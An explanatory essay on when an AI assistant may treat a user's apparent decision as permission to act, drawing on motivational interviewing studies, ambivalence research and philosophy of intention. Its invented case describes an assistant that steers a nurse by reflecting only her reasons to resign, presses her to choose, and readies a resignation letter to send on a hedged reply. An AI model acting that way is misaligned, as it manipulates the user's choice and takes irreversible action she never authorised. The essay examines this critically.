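# When an AI should treat a user's resolved ambivalence as permission to act

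## The question and the background it needs

People bring personal decisions to AI assistants, and some assistants can carry those decisions out by sending a resignation, cancelling a treatment or booking a move. A person may begin such a conversation torn and end it sounding decided. Does that change in how she talks give the assistant permission to act? The question is partly psychological, because the answer depends on what people's words reveal about their decisions and how far a conversation can shape those decisions. It also concerns consent, because a person can decide to do something without asking anyone else to do it for her. Psychologists call being torn in this way ambivalence, which means having real motives for and against the same action at the same time.

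### An invented case

In this invented case, a nurse named Maya spends an evening asking an AI assistant with access to her email whether she should resign and retrain for another career. Early on, she says that she loves her team and can't afford a gap in pay, but that night shifts are wearing her out and she wants work she can still do at sixty. The assistant mostly restates her reasons to leave and invites her to say more about them, and the team and the pay stop coming up. Then it asks her to choose between staying and leaving. "Maybe both, part-time," she writes. It asks again, and she writes, "Okay, I guess I should just do it." The assistant has already drafted a resignation letter and has it ready to send.

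People commonly ask AI models for advice about their own decisions. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users. In roughly 38,000 of those, people asked what they themselves should do, often with the words "Should I…?" About 26% of these requests, or about 10,000 conversations, concerned work and careers, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* The counts do not show how many people were torn, or how many had an assistant that could act for them.

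If the assistant now sends the letter on the strength of Maya's last message, it is relying on an inference, whether or not anyone designed it that way:

1. Maya was torn about resigning.
2. She now speaks for one side only.
3. So she has decided.
4. The decision is her own.
5. Deciding amounts to asking the assistant to act, and to act now.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these steps. The transcript plainly shows that Maya was torn. Whether she now speaks for one side is less clear than it seems, because her "it" might mean resigning or the part-time arrangement she had proposed one message earlier.

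To judge whether she has decided, which is a question about her state of mind, the useful evidence comes from research on how ambivalence ends and from studies of counseling sessions. Those studies have compared what clients say with what they later do and found that some kinds of talk predict later behavior. Whether the decision is her own is a causal question, because it depends on whether she would have made the same decision if the assistant had asked about her team as often as it asked about her night shifts. Experiments can help answer it by varying how a counselor or an AI system conducts a conversation and measuring the conclusions people reach.

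Step 5 concerns authorization, which is a communication from the user that makes it permissible for the assistant to take a particular action on her behalf. No experiment could establish this step by itself, and the relevant work is in theories of consent and delegated authority. Facts still matter, especially about what users expect an assistant to do when they type a given sentence.

The inference is sound only if every step holds, so moderate confidence in each step does not justify much confidence in the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that steps 3, 4 and 5 each held in nine out of ten conversations in which all the earlier steps held. The full inference would then be sound in about 73 conversations out of 100, and in the other 27 the assistant would send a letter it had no right to send. Asking "Shall I send it?" first would supply much of what step 5 lacks, but it would do less for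 steps 3 and 4, because a person who says yes at the end of the same conversation is under the same influences.

### From adviser to agent

A system that only produces text could have written Maya's letter, but sending it takes an AI agent. The term has no standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf," while Anthropic's definition stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's older textbook definition, in which an agent is anything that can perceive its environment through sensors and act in it through effectors. An assistant that reads Maya's mailbox and sends messages from it fits all three definitions.

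In practice, the difference depends on tools, which are functions the language model can call to reach something outside itself. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, as when the assistant searches Maya's inbox for the notice period in her contract. Reasoning tools analyze data, for instance by comparing the cost of a training course with her savings. Action tools change something in the outside world, and the assistant would need one to send the letter. From here on, "execution" means an assistant carrying out an action with effects outside the conversation.

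Stein collected 177,436 publicly posted agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and estimated their use from download counts. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. These figures are better evidence of agents' capacity to act than of their role in life decisions, because software development accounted for 90% of the downloads and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. Stein also grades tools by stakes, using ratings of how much decisions matter in the occupation each tool supports. Those grades are useful for monitoring an economy, but they cannot identify Maya's case because the same tool can send a lunch invitation or a resignation.

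Stein treats an agent's autonomy as a matter of how it is configured. Alexa and Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, whereas a developer can set a coding agent to complete many steps from a single instruction. So if Maya told two assistants with the same access to her mailbox "I guess I should just do it," one could send the letter while the other asked what she meant.

An AI agent can send Maya's resignation letter to her manager in a second or two. With an adviser that can only talk, she would have to copy the letter into an email, address it and press send. She might well leave that until the next day, after a night's sleep and perhaps a conversation with someone who knows her finances. Nobody designed these delays as safeguards, but each one gives her a chance to notice that she does not want to resign. Without them, a misreading of Maya that would have led only to bad advice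 leads to a resignation, and her manager may start looking for her replacement.

Users do not always know which sort of assistant they are talking to. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role in the exchange was. Some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go, a pattern the researchers named "prompt gambling." This uncertainty complicates step 5, because Maya's last message is a remark about her own life if she is using the assistant to think aloud, but might be an instruction if she believes it acts on what she types.

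### Motivational interviewing

Counselors worked with ambivalent people long before AI assistants did. Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counseling method that helps people resolve ambivalence by drawing out their own reasons for change. *The evolution of motivational interviewing* (Miller, 2023) traces the method to an unexpected result in psychologist William Miller's comparison of behavior therapies for problem drinking. Three supervisors had rated the nine therapists on empathy. The therapies worked about equally well, but the empathy ratings accounted for two-thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later, which is surprisingly high even allowing for the small number of therapists.

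In 1982 Miller spent a sabbatical at a clinic near Bergen, Norway, where the staff role-played their difficult clients and kept interrupting him to ask why he had responded as he did. His answers became a discussion paper and then, in 1983, the first published description of MI. Stephen Rollnick was one of the journal's reviewers, and Miller later met him by chance in Sydney. They published their first textbook in 1991, and Miller credits Rollnick with adding the idea of resolving ambivalence.

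The method was a reaction to the addiction treatment of its day, which in the United States was often confrontational. Miller and Rollnick (2013) write in *Motivational Interviewing* that when a helper argues for change with someone who is ambivalent, the person tends to argue the other side. They call the helper's urge to argue the "righting reflex." Their alternative is to have the client voice the reasons for change, because people trust their own opinions more than other people's, and voicing one side tends to move the speaker toward it. That second observation is the working principle of MI and also a reason to be careful about step 4.

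*Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from SAMHSA, the US agency for substance use and mental health services, describes four processes in motivational interviewing (MI). In engaging, the counselor and client build a trusting working relationship. In focusing, they agree on a direction and on the particular change they will discuss. In evoking, the core of the method, the counselor draws out the client's own motives for that change. In planning, they work out how the client will make it. The processes overlap, and the counselor may return to an earlier one at any point.

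Maya's last few messages most closely resemble the transition from evoking to planning. In SAMHSA's manual, the counselor asks an open question at that point, such as "What do you think you will do about your drinking?" If the client answers with an intention to change, they move on to a plan. If the answer leans back toward the status quo, the counselor returns to evoking, and the manual warns against moving on to planning with a client who is not ready. Maya's assistant asked her to choose between two options, and when she chose neither and said "maybe both, part-time," it asked her to choose again. A counselor following the manual would probably have taken that answer as a reason to go back and find out what she wanted to keep.

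MI also has terms for what torn people say. Change talk is what a person says in favor of changing, such as Maya's remark that she wants work she can still do at sixty. Sustain talk is what a person says in favor of keeping things as they are, such as Maya's saying that she cannot afford a gap in pay. The two often appear in the same sentence, and Miller and Rollnick call "Yes, but…" the cadence of ambivalence.

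Commitment language is narrower. It states that a person will do something, not just that they want, need or are able to do it. Miller gives "I will" and "I promise" as typical forms and separates them from statements of need, such as "I have to" or "I must." He also sets apart a middle group, including "I am willing" and "probably will," that leans toward action without promising it and would not be enough for swearing an oath or entering into a contract. Maya's closing message comes closer to commitment language than anything else in the conversation, but it falls short. "I should" sounds most like a statement of need, and "I guess" weakens it further. "I'm going to hand in my notice on Monday" would qualify. So a trained listener would not mark the sentence that might trigger sending the letter as a commitment.

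Even clear commitment language is distinct from the decision itself. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) proposes that such language signals a private event, something like a decision or an acceptance, which produces both the words and the later change. Chanting "I will change" a hundred times would presumably do nothing. Miller and Rose compare this event to a couple's engagement, which happens between two people, may or may not be announced, and is different from the marriage. The analogy was meant for clients and their drinking, but it fits the gap between steps 3 and 5 rather well. Maya could have decided to leave nursing without having asked anyone to act on that decision.

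### How far the comparison holds

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a useful comparison because it also involves a skilled speaker working with someone who is ambivalent, and researchers have studied it closely for four decades. By Miller's count, more than 1,900 controlled trials had involved MI by 2022, and researchers had developed detailed methods for coding what counselors and clients say to each other. Research on AI advice does not yet have comparable depth.

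An MI counselor draws out and reinforces change talk in preference to sustain talk. When the assistant restated only Maya's reasons to leave, it did roughly what a trained counselor does on purpose. But the counselor does it in the service of a change that the client has taken on as a goal, and SAMHSA says that nothing counts as a change goal "until the client says so." Maya had asked whether to resign, and nobody had agreed that resigning was the goal.

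MI research also gives a reason not to treat every user as undecided. Miller reports that MI is known to be a poor choice in only one case, when people are already ready to change, because it can delay or diminish their progress. He suspects that the counselor is using the wrong process with them, still drawing out reasons to change when the client wants a plan. An assistant that kept exploring Maya's feelings after she had made up her mind would make the same mistake, and she might reasonably find it insulting.

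The comparison fails because in MI the client carries out the change, while in Maya's case the assistant does. SAMHSA tells counselors that they do not make change happen and that people make their own decisions about taking action. A client who says on Tuesday that she will stop drinking still has to fill the prescription, go to the meeting and walk past the bar on Friday, and at each point she can find out that she was less decided than she sounded. If the counselor pushed too hard or misheard her, the usual result is that nothing happens. MI could therefore work despite a good deal of error in judging whether clients had really decided, because their own conduct would correct it. Maya's assistant takes the next step after her last message, so it has no such check unless someone builds one in.

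## What it means for ambivalence to be resolved

We can't tell whether Maya has decided just by checking whether her doubts are gone, because people often decide while they still have doubts, and doubts can subside without a decision.

Ambivalence about an action is resolved when the person has decided whether to do it, was aware of her real motives on both sides when she decided, and treats the question as closed. She can still reopen it for a new reason, such as an offer of day shifts, but she does not do so just because she is tired or in a different mood. Resolution does not require change, so Maya's ambivalence would be just as resolved if she had decided to stay in nursing.

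Resolving ambivalence in this sense takes more than making a decision. A nurse who angrily quits after one bad shift has made a decision, but she may not have thought about the colleagues she will miss, and she may be as torn as ever once she calms down.

### Measuring the conflict

If a researcher asked Maya to rate resigning on a single scale from bad to good, she might choose the middle, but so might someone who had no feelings about it. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, warn that researchers often mistake ambivalence for neutrality in this way. Researchers can avoid this by asking two questions: how positively the person evaluates the thing when she considers only its positive aspects, and how negatively she evaluates it when she considers only its negative aspects.

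Researchers then combine the two ratings, P for the positive side and N for the negative. A common formula is the Griffin index, which takes its name from one of the three psychologists who proposed it in 1995:

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The formula averages the strengths of the two sides and subtracts the gap between them, so a person scores high when both sides are strong and nearly equal.

Suppose Maya rates the positive side of resigning at 5 and the negative side at 4, on scales from 0 to 5. The average is 4.5 and the gap is 1, so her ambivalence score is 3.5. If the negative rating later drops to 1, the average is 3 and the gap is 4, so her score is −1. A score below zero only means that ambivalence is low. When the positive rating P is larger than the negative rating N, the formula simplifies to (3N − P)/2, so a one-point change in the weaker side moves the score three times as far as a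 one-point change in the stronger side.

The index measures how evenly matched a person's evaluations are, not whether she has decided. Maya could score 3.5 on the day she enrolls in a training course, or −1 without having formed any intention, as most people do about pleasant things they never get around to doing. Someone who feels nothing either way scores 0, which is higher than −1, even though she is no more torn.

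Deciding can also lower a person's ambivalence score. *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment* (Buttlar, Pauer and van Harreveld, 2025) reviews many experiments, beginning with Jack Brehm's in 1956, in which people who had to pick between two options afterward liked the chosen one more and the rejected one less. So even if a low score did accompany a decision, it would not show that the person's doubts had faded before they decided.

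### Having a conflict and feeling torn

Researchers calculate the Griffin index from a person's separate positive and negative evaluations. Psychologists sometimes call the result objective ambivalence, although it still depends on what people report. Subjective ambivalence is the feeling of being torn, which researchers measure by asking people how conflicted, mixed or indecisive they feel.

Having both positive and negative views of something is only moderately related to feeling torn about it. In *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996), 323 psychology students gave separate positive and negative ratings, from 0 to 10, to topics that included legalized abortion, a tuition increase at their own university, White Castle hamburgers and their mothers. About half an hour before or after, they rated how torn they felt. The Griffin index, which is calculated from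 the positive and negative ratings, correlated with feeling torn at .44, as well as any of the older formulas did. That correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how torn the students felt.

Among students who had almost nothing to set against their main view (a rating of 0 or 1 on the weaker side), those with a stronger main view felt less torn. Once the weaker side rose above 1, the strength of the main view made no detectable difference. These are correlations across topics, and nobody was making a life decision, so they are only suggestive. But if the pattern carries over, an assistant that helps Maya find more reasons to leave probably wouldn't make her feel much less torn while she still has her team and her pay in mind, though she would feel less torn if she stopped thinking about them.

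Buttlar and colleagues explain why a person can have a serious conflict and not feel it. People feel torn mainly when both sides come to mind at the same time and both matter to the choice in front of them, so someone who thinks of only one side may not feel the conflict. In one study they describe, among people with mixed views on abortion or capital punishment, those who could call up both sides quickly felt most torn. People with one-sided views can also feel torn because they suspect there is information they haven't seen, know others disagree, or wish they felt differently.

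A person can give a clear answer while still feeling a good deal of pull toward the other side. In mouse-tracking experiments that Schneider and Schwarz review, participants moved a cursor from the bottom of a screen to a "positive" or "negative" button at the top. The cursor's path was fairly straight when they felt one way about something, but when they were ambivalent it bent toward the button they did not choose, and they took longer. The final click was the same in both cases, and a chat transcript contains only the equivalent of that click, the answer the user gave.

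### States that look like resolution

Feeling torn is unpleasant, and people deal with it in two broad ways. They can work on the conflict itself, by looking for information or rethinking what they value, or they can ease the discomfort. Buttlar and colleagues list several ways of easing it, including putting off the decision, shifting responsibility for it and pushing one side out of mind. None of these changes the underlying evaluations, so the researchers expect the conflict to return when the person next has to choose. This is a prediction from their model, though it fits studies in which people felt torn about the same things for months or even years.

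When people lack the motivation or mental resources to work on a conflict, they tend to relieve the discomfort it causes instead, so fatigue makes this easier route more likely. At eleven at night, Maya might accept any answer that let her stop thinking. She might also feel relieved after giving one, but that relief could come from ending the discussion. If she would have felt just as relieved after writing "okay, I'll stay," the relief is no evidence that she wants to leave.

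Deference is harder to judge. Maya may really intend to resign, but if her only reason is that the assistant seemed to think she should, she has let it weigh the decision for her, even though she will live with the consequences. Yet some people who take advice have resolved their ambivalence. A patient who thinks through the downsides of an operation and then follows her surgeon's recommendation has considered her own motives and decided whose judgment to trust.

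When someone stops mentioning one side of their ambivalence, an observer has even less evidence to judge by, since the person may have dealt with those motives or just stopped talking about them. A passing mood can produce a sincere and fairly strong intention that the person drops the next morning without having learned anything new. Any of these states could have led Maya to type "Okay, I guess I should just do it."

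### Whether the losing side has to go

Under the definition, a person can still want what she has decided against. Philosophers disagree about how much of this wanting is compatible with having made up one's mind, and much of their debate responds to Harry Frankfurt.

*Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005) starts from the human capacity to step back from a desire and take a position on it. Frankfurt argues that merely having a desire does not give a person a reason to act on it: "What it gives him is a problem." The person can identify with the desire, giving it some place among his priorities, or disown it, giving it none. Frankfurt imagines a father who has a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. Because the father rejects the impulse completely, he does not have even a weak reason to act on it. Making a decision means making up one's mind in this way, and a person does it wholeheartedly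 when he fully identifies with the desire that moves him.

For Frankfurt, ambivalence can be resolved even if the losing desire remains. In earlier essays he wrote that a wholehearted person can still face inner conflict, provided she is firmly on one side of it. Maya was divided against herself until she resolved her ambivalence, and now she opposes a desire that she no longer treats as her own.

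He also compared making up one's mind to checking a sum. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the person who stops checking has decided that no further checking is warranted, even if she thinks she may later have reason to revise the answer. The comparison helps distinguish closing a question from being certain of the answer, and from stopping out of boredom.

It makes much more sense for the father to disown his impulse than for Maya to disown her affection for her colleagues, which she has no reason to reject. In *Ambivalence*, Swindell (2010) argues that Frankfurt failed to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A person may be unsure whether to accept a desire as her own, or she may accept two desires and be unsure which to act on now. Someone who wants children and also wants to give everything to a career may accept both wishes without hesitation and still not know what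 to do.

Swindell uses this distinction to separate two degrees of ambivalence. In the "paralyzing" kind, the person never settles on which desire to act on. Swindell's example is a 70-year-old man, paralyzed from the neck down after a car accident, who had to choose between staying on a ventilator and having it withdrawn. After several weeks of talking with his family, his physicians and an ethicist, he still did not know what he wanted. In the "residual" kind, the person settles on one desire but still feels the pull of the alternative. Swindell's example is John, who is engaged and has a young daughter. He feels called to the priesthood but chooses his family. He starts couples therapy and turns his thoughts elsewhere when he wants to look at a website for priests, but he still feels the pull whenever he drives past a church.

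In *Self to Self*, David Velleman objects to the ideal of wholeheartedness itself. He discusses a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the man became ill because he tried to treat the hatred as foreign to him, which is uncomfortably close to Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence. Velleman grants that Frankfurt recommends conscious rejection, not repression, but thinks the man would have done better to accept his ambivalence and let the hostility mix with the love. He suspects that people find wholeheartedness attractive partly because their own mixed feelings frighten them.

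Patricia Marino also argues that a person can stay divided without being defective as an agent. In *In Defense of Ambivalence*, Feldman and Hazlett keep Frankfurt's distinction between ambivalence and wholeheartedness but deny that wholeheartedness is an ideal, because ambivalence sometimes makes a person's life better. Davenport (2015) defends Frankfurt in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, arguing that a critique inspired by Velleman's misses the best version of Frankfurt's position, which he finds in Frankfurt's earlier work.

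Much of this dispute is about what a healthy self looks like, which an assistant does not need to settle. Velleman's argument is a good reason not to require Maya to disown her love for her team before counting her as decided, but it does not explain what deciding adds for someone who remains divided.

In Michael Bratman's theory, an intention is a different kind of state from a desire. A person can want to go to two parties on the same night, but once she intends to go to one of them, where she will be is settled and she starts planning around it, for example by arranging a ride and telling her friends. She also resists reopening the question, since she could not plan anything if she reconsidered every time she felt a contrary wish. Velleman calls Bratman's account a promising alternative to Frankfurt's.

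Richard Holton adds that people form some intentions because they expect to waver. Someone who resolves on Sunday to run on Monday morning knows that she will not feel like it when the alarm goes off. Her reluctance then does not show that she never decided, because she made the resolution to overcome it. Holton accepts that revising a resolution can be reasonable, for instance if the runner wakes up with a fever.

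Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par," meaning that neither is better but they are not equal either. If Maya's two careers were exactly equal, a small raise in one would make it the better choice, but in many hard choices a small raise doesn't settle the matter. Chang holds that in such cases a person can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself reasons she did not have before. Critics worry that this lets people create reasons out of nothing. But even a weaker version of her claim, that people may commit to an option when their reasons don't determine the choice, limits what an assistant can work out by itself. If Maya's options are on a par, an assistant can't learn what she has decided by weighing her pros and cons, because she has to make the decision herself.

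### Three hard cases

A man decides to move across the country to be near his daughter. He has hired the movers, but he grieves for the town where he has lived for forty years and cries when he packs the kitchen. If resolving his ambivalence required him to disown his love of the town, he would not have resolved it, which seems plainly wrong. On the other accounts he has resolved it, because he sides with going and has built plans on that decision. Swindell would lead one to expect this grief from someone who still values the option he gave up. Swindell also distinguishes regretting how one ranked two desires from regretting that one had to rank them at all. The man seems to have the second kind of regret, which is not a criticism of the decision.

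Buttlar and colleagues describe research in which ambivalent people became physiologically aroused when they learned that they would have to commit to one side of an issue, and stayed aroused after they had chosen. In their model, discomfort continues after the decision but changes from uncertainty about what to do into feelings such as regret or guilt about what one has done. Lingering doubt therefore doesn't mean that a person hasn't decided. If an assistant waited for this man to stop feeling sad, it might never book his move.

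The second case is a woman whose doubts have not come up for twenty minutes. Frankfurt's account has some trouble with her. He says that people identify with their own motives by default, usually without noticing, and elsewhere he describes wholeheartedness as an absence of restlessness or resistance. She is not restless, so she might seem to count as wholehearted. Frankfurt can reply that a wholehearted person has taken a side in whatever conflict she has, and that this woman has taken no position on doubts she is not thinking about. This is a good reply, but it means that being calm is not enough to make her wholehearted.

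Bratman's account does not settle her case from the transcript either. She may have formed an intention to leave or may only be enjoying the thought of it, and both would sound much the same for twenty minutes. She may voice no doubts because she worked through them last spring, or because she won't think of her mortgage until she closes the laptop, so their absence does not show that she decided. Counseling researchers have directly studied the separate question of how well sustain talk predicts what people go on to do.

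The last person changes her mind every evening. She decides to resign on Monday and to stay on Tuesday, and she means it each time. Frankfurt's theory, applied to one evening at a time, might count her as wholehearted on both. But he distinguishes being of one mind at a moment from caring about something, which involves wanting to keep wanting it, and she fails that test. For Bratman, an intention that rarely lasts overnight cannot serve its purpose, because nobody can rely on it when giving notice or enrolling in a course. Velleman's defense of divided people gives little reason to call her ambivalence resolved, since it shows at most that her condition may be healthy.

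Buttlar and colleagues offer an explanation of how she got there. People who are torn often look for information that favors the side they are leaning toward. If she reads about new careers on Monday and about the risks of leaving on Tuesday, Tuesday's reading undoes the effect of Monday's. She works on the conflict every night but makes no progress because she never reconciles the two sides.

Her ambivalence is unresolved because she switches without learning anything new, although no single evening's transcript would show this. The definition sets no minimum number of days for an intention to last, and a person who changes her mind once, for a reason, may well have decided both times. If this woman used Maya's assistant, whether it sent her resignation letter would depend on which evening she opened it.

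## What a person's talk about change predicts, and how counselors shape it

One evening's transcript can't show how a person will feel the next day. Counseling researchers address this by recording a session, coding what the client says and finding out months later what the client did. Their results show how well people's words predict what they will do, which bears on step 3 of the inference about Maya, that she has decided. The results also bear on step 4, that the decision is her own, because counselors have a good deal of influence over what clients say.

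### How strongly people say it

Coders who study MI mark each relevant remark in a recording as change talk or sustain talk, and many also sort remarks by type, such as desire, reason, need or commitment. The easiest measure is frequency, the number of such remarks the client makes. Coders can also rate strength, which is how much conviction a remark carries. *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with two remarks about drinking. "I guess my drinking is creating problems for me" and "I hate what drinking has done to me!" each count as one reason to change, but only the second is strong. Maya's closing message would also add one to the count, though a coder would probably rate it as weak.

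Amrhein, Miller and colleagues (2003), in *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes*, coded videotaped sessions with 84 drug users for how strongly and how often they voiced a commitment. They also recorded the proportion of days each person stayed off drugs, at intake and 3, 6, 9 and 12 months later, and used it to sort the clients into three groups. "Maintainers" had many abstinent days throughout, "changers" started with few and later had many, and "strugglers" started with few and never got beyond a moderate number. The strength of clients' commitment followed a different pattern in each group and predicted abstinence, but how often they voiced a commitment did not.

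The strength of clients' language was informative at the point when they were evaluating a plan for change. How strongly they expressed desire, reasons, need and ability predicted how strongly they then committed themselves, but commitment strength better predicted abstinence. Amrhein and colleagues took this to suggest that the other kinds of talk affect behavior through commitment. Clients who had answered a self-report checklist dishonestly sounded about as committed as the strugglers, so it may be harder to fake conviction in speech than to give false answers in writing.

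This was one sample of 84 people, and the researchers formed the groups from the outcomes that the talk was supposed to predict. Some later support comes from a study by Jacques Gaume's group, described by Magill and colleagues, in which the strength of young men's change talk, not its frequency, was associated with improvements in their drinking. If the pattern holds for decisions like Maya's, it matters how firmly she speaks and what she is speaking about. The drug users were responding to a definite plan, but nobody had asked Maya when she would leave or how she would pay for a course.

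### Counting arguments for and against

Coders often disagree about how strong a statement is, so most researchers have counted statements instead. Magill, Gaume and colleagues (2014), in *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*, pooled 12 studies with a total of 1,004 people, most of them adult drinkers. The hypothesis is that skilled motivational interviewing leads clients to voice more change talk and less sustain talk, and that this shift leads them to change their behavior.

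Change talk did not detectably predict later improvement. The pooled correlation between the two was .06, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sustain talk did predict outcomes. Its correlation with improvement was −.24, so clients who argued more for staying as they were tended to do worse.

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) covered 36 studies and 3,025 participants. Change talk again did not predict later behavior, with a correlation of almost exactly zero (95% CI −.06 to .06). The correlation for sustain talk was .19 (95% CI .15 to .24).

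Both the −.24 from 2014 and the .19 from 2018 link sustain talk to worse outcomes. The signs differ because in 2014 the researchers scored outcomes so that a higher number meant improvement, while in 2018 a higher number meant more drinking, drug use or other risky behavior. Both times, the researchers also tested the balance between change talk and sustain talk, which in 2018 was change statements as a share of all change and sustain statements. Clients whose talk leaned further toward change did a little better.

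All figures in the table use the 2018 scoring, so a positive number means more of the risky behavior at follow-up. The last row comes from the study of statement types by Magill, Bernstein and colleagues.

| Analysis | People | Change talk | Sustain talk | Balance toward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 12 studies | 1,004 | −.06 (not significant) | .24 | −.12 |
| 2018, 36 studies | 3,025 | about 0 (not significant) | .19 | −.16 |
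| 2018, statement types, 13 studies | 1,556 | .03 (not significant) | .20 | −.17 |

In the larger 2018 analysis, more sustain talk went with worse outcomes in 22 of the 24 samples that measured both. Change talk had a statistically significant correlation with outcomes in only three of 24 samples. Clients with more change talk did better in two of those and worse in the third.

*A multivariate meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process and outcome* (Pace and colleagues, 2017), by a separate team, found the same asymmetry. Across 19 studies and 2,614 people, sustain talk predicted worse outcomes and change talk was unrelated to them. Both teams pooled a fairly small literature and probably used many of the same studies, so this is limited as independent confirmation. The 13 studies in the table's last row are all among the 36.

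Magill, Bernstein and colleagues split client talk into seven types: reasons, desires, needs, abilities, commitments, steps already taken, and a leftover category for hypothetical or indirect remarks. When they counted how often each type occurred, no type of change talk predicted less addictive behavior, not even commitments, which one might expect to do better than the others. Talk in the leftover category, such as a drinker saying he could quit if he spent a month on a desert island, was associated with slightly more addictive behavior. That result disappeared when the researchers removed any one of several studies, so it may mean little.

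The types of sustain talk that predicted more addictive behavior were reasons, desires, statements about ability and the leftover category. Reasons had the largest correlation, about .16. Outright refusals to change did not predict behavior, perhaps because they are rare. Maya's objections about her team and her pay belong to the predictive types.

### What .19 means for one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that two measures have in common. The square of .19 is .036, so differences in sustain talk account for less than 4% of the variation in how clients did. The rest comes from other factors, including measurement error.

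Another common way to picture the correlation is to add half of it to 50%. Imagine 200 clients, divided into the 100 who voiced more sustain talk and the 100 who voiced less. If sustain talk were unrelated to outcomes, 50 of each group would end up in the half of clients who did worse. With a correlation of .19, about 60 of those who voiced more would end up there, and about 40 of those who voiced less. This method overstates the difference a bit. If both measures follow a bell curve and researchers split each at its midpoint, the figures are closer to 56 and 44.

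A counselor who predicted a poor outcome for everyone with a lot of sustain talk would therefore be wrong about four times in ten, at best. Correlations this small are normal in research on therapy sessions. CASAA's *Project ELICIT*, a project page from the University of New Mexico's addiction research center, reports that client talk explains at least as much of the variation in outcomes as more familiar measures such as self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can do something. Small correlations can help improve a treatment given to thousands of people, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a particular person has made up her mind.

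The asymmetry is the more useful part for an assistant. If Maya keeps raising objections, the assistant has a modest reason to doubt that she has decided, but the number of reasons she gives for leaving is hardly evidence either way.

### Why change talk predicts so little

One likely reason is that change talk is easy to produce. A client in an alcohol program knows which answers the counselor hopes to hear. Magill and colleagues point to what Miller and Rollnick call "dubious change talk," which a client offers to please the counselor or out of wishful thinking. Counselors don't encourage sustain talk, except in exercises where they ask for pros and cons. A client who says during an alcohol program that he likes drinking is saying something the counselor isn't encouraging him to say, so there is more reason to believe him.

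The same probably goes for Maya. By the end of the evening she had answered a series of questions about why she might leave, so one more remark in favor of leaving was easy to make. Her "maybe both, part-time" is more informative, because the assistant had not invited it.

*From in-session behaviors to drinking outcomes* (Moyers and colleagues, 2009) does report a direct link from change talk to drinking. However, when Magill, Apodaca and colleagues gathered simple correlations from the field, the correlation for the same study's 118 clients was .04. Whether change talk seems to matter can therefore depend on statistical choices, such as what else to adjust for and which follow-up to use. CASAA's *Project PREMIR*, an analysis of 118 therapy tapes from a large alcohol trial, also found support for a link at the end of treatment, but change talk explained only a small share of the variation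 in drinking.

When people say things may also matter. Miller and Rose suggested looking for a rise in change talk over the course of a session, since a client who resolves their ambivalence should sound different at the end than at the start. A total for the whole session would miss this. Magill, Bernstein and colleagues also describe a 2018 study in which clients who went on to use more drugs or alcohol had voiced more sustain talk early in the session. So Maya's worries may still count, even though she voiced them much earlier in the conversation.

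Kuerbis, Houser and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between in-session commitment language and daily self-reported commitment*, tested more directly whether people who sound committed in a session still feel committed at home. The 48 participants had received therapy in a trial of MI for drinking. The researchers measured how often and how strongly participants stated commitment in two sessions, and whether the strength rose during each session. They then compared these measures with 21 days of participants' reports on how committed they were to abstaining or to avoiding heavy drinking.

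Commitment expressed in the session was weakly and negatively related to daily commitment to abstain, and unrelated to daily commitment to avoid heavy drinking. The daily reports predicted how much people drank, but the session statements alone did not. Forty-eight participants are too few to rely on the negative relation, and people who volunteer for an alcohol trial may differ from people weighing up a career. But if the result is even roughly right, sending Maya a short message on each of the next few days would reveal more about her decision than any analysis of what she typed that night.

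### How counselors change what clients say

The Magill meta-analyses also cover the other half of the hypothesis, that counselors affect how clients talk. Researchers count how often counselors use the skills that MI recommends, chiefly open questions, affirmations and reflections. In a reflection, the counselor restates the client's meaning. A simple reflection stays close to her words, as in "You're not happy about this," while a complex one adds to them. In an example from Magill, Gaume and colleagues, the counselor tells the same client that she is at the end of her rope and thinks "you're ready to finally get serious about making changes." If she agrees, she is accepting a conclusion that came partly from the counselor.

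In the 36-study analysis, counselors who used more of these skills had clients who voiced more change talk, with a correlation of .55, which is large for this field. But their clients also voiced more sustain talk, with a correlation of .40. The Pace analysis shows the same pattern, which also holds for a counselor's overall manner. Therapists rated higher on empathy had clients who voiced more of both, so good listening seems to bring out people's doubts about changing as well as their hopes.

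Both figures overstate how much counselors influence what clients say next. People say more of everything in a long session, so most counts rise together. Some researchers have avoided this problem by looking at what the client says immediately after the counselor speaks. In the 2014 analysis, studies that did this gave a correlation of .09 between the recommended skills and change talk, compared with .52 in studies that used session totals. For sustain talk, the correlations were −.01 and .24. The stricter method therefore still shows an influence on change talk, though a much smaller one, and no increase in sustain talk.

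Even so, the comparison with Maya is uncomfortable, because clients in a typical MI session, where the counselor listens well, keep raising objections. Maya stopped raising hers after the assistant began restating only her reasons to leave, as one would expect if she had noticed which of her remarks got a response.

A measure of balance does not solve this, because a helper can change it without changing the person's mind. Suppose Maya makes six remarks in favor of leaving and two in favor of staying, so 75% of her remarks favor change. The assistant then asks her to say more about night shifts, and she adds six remarks about being tired. The figure rises to 86%, although her reasons to stay are as strong as before and she may have had no new thoughts.

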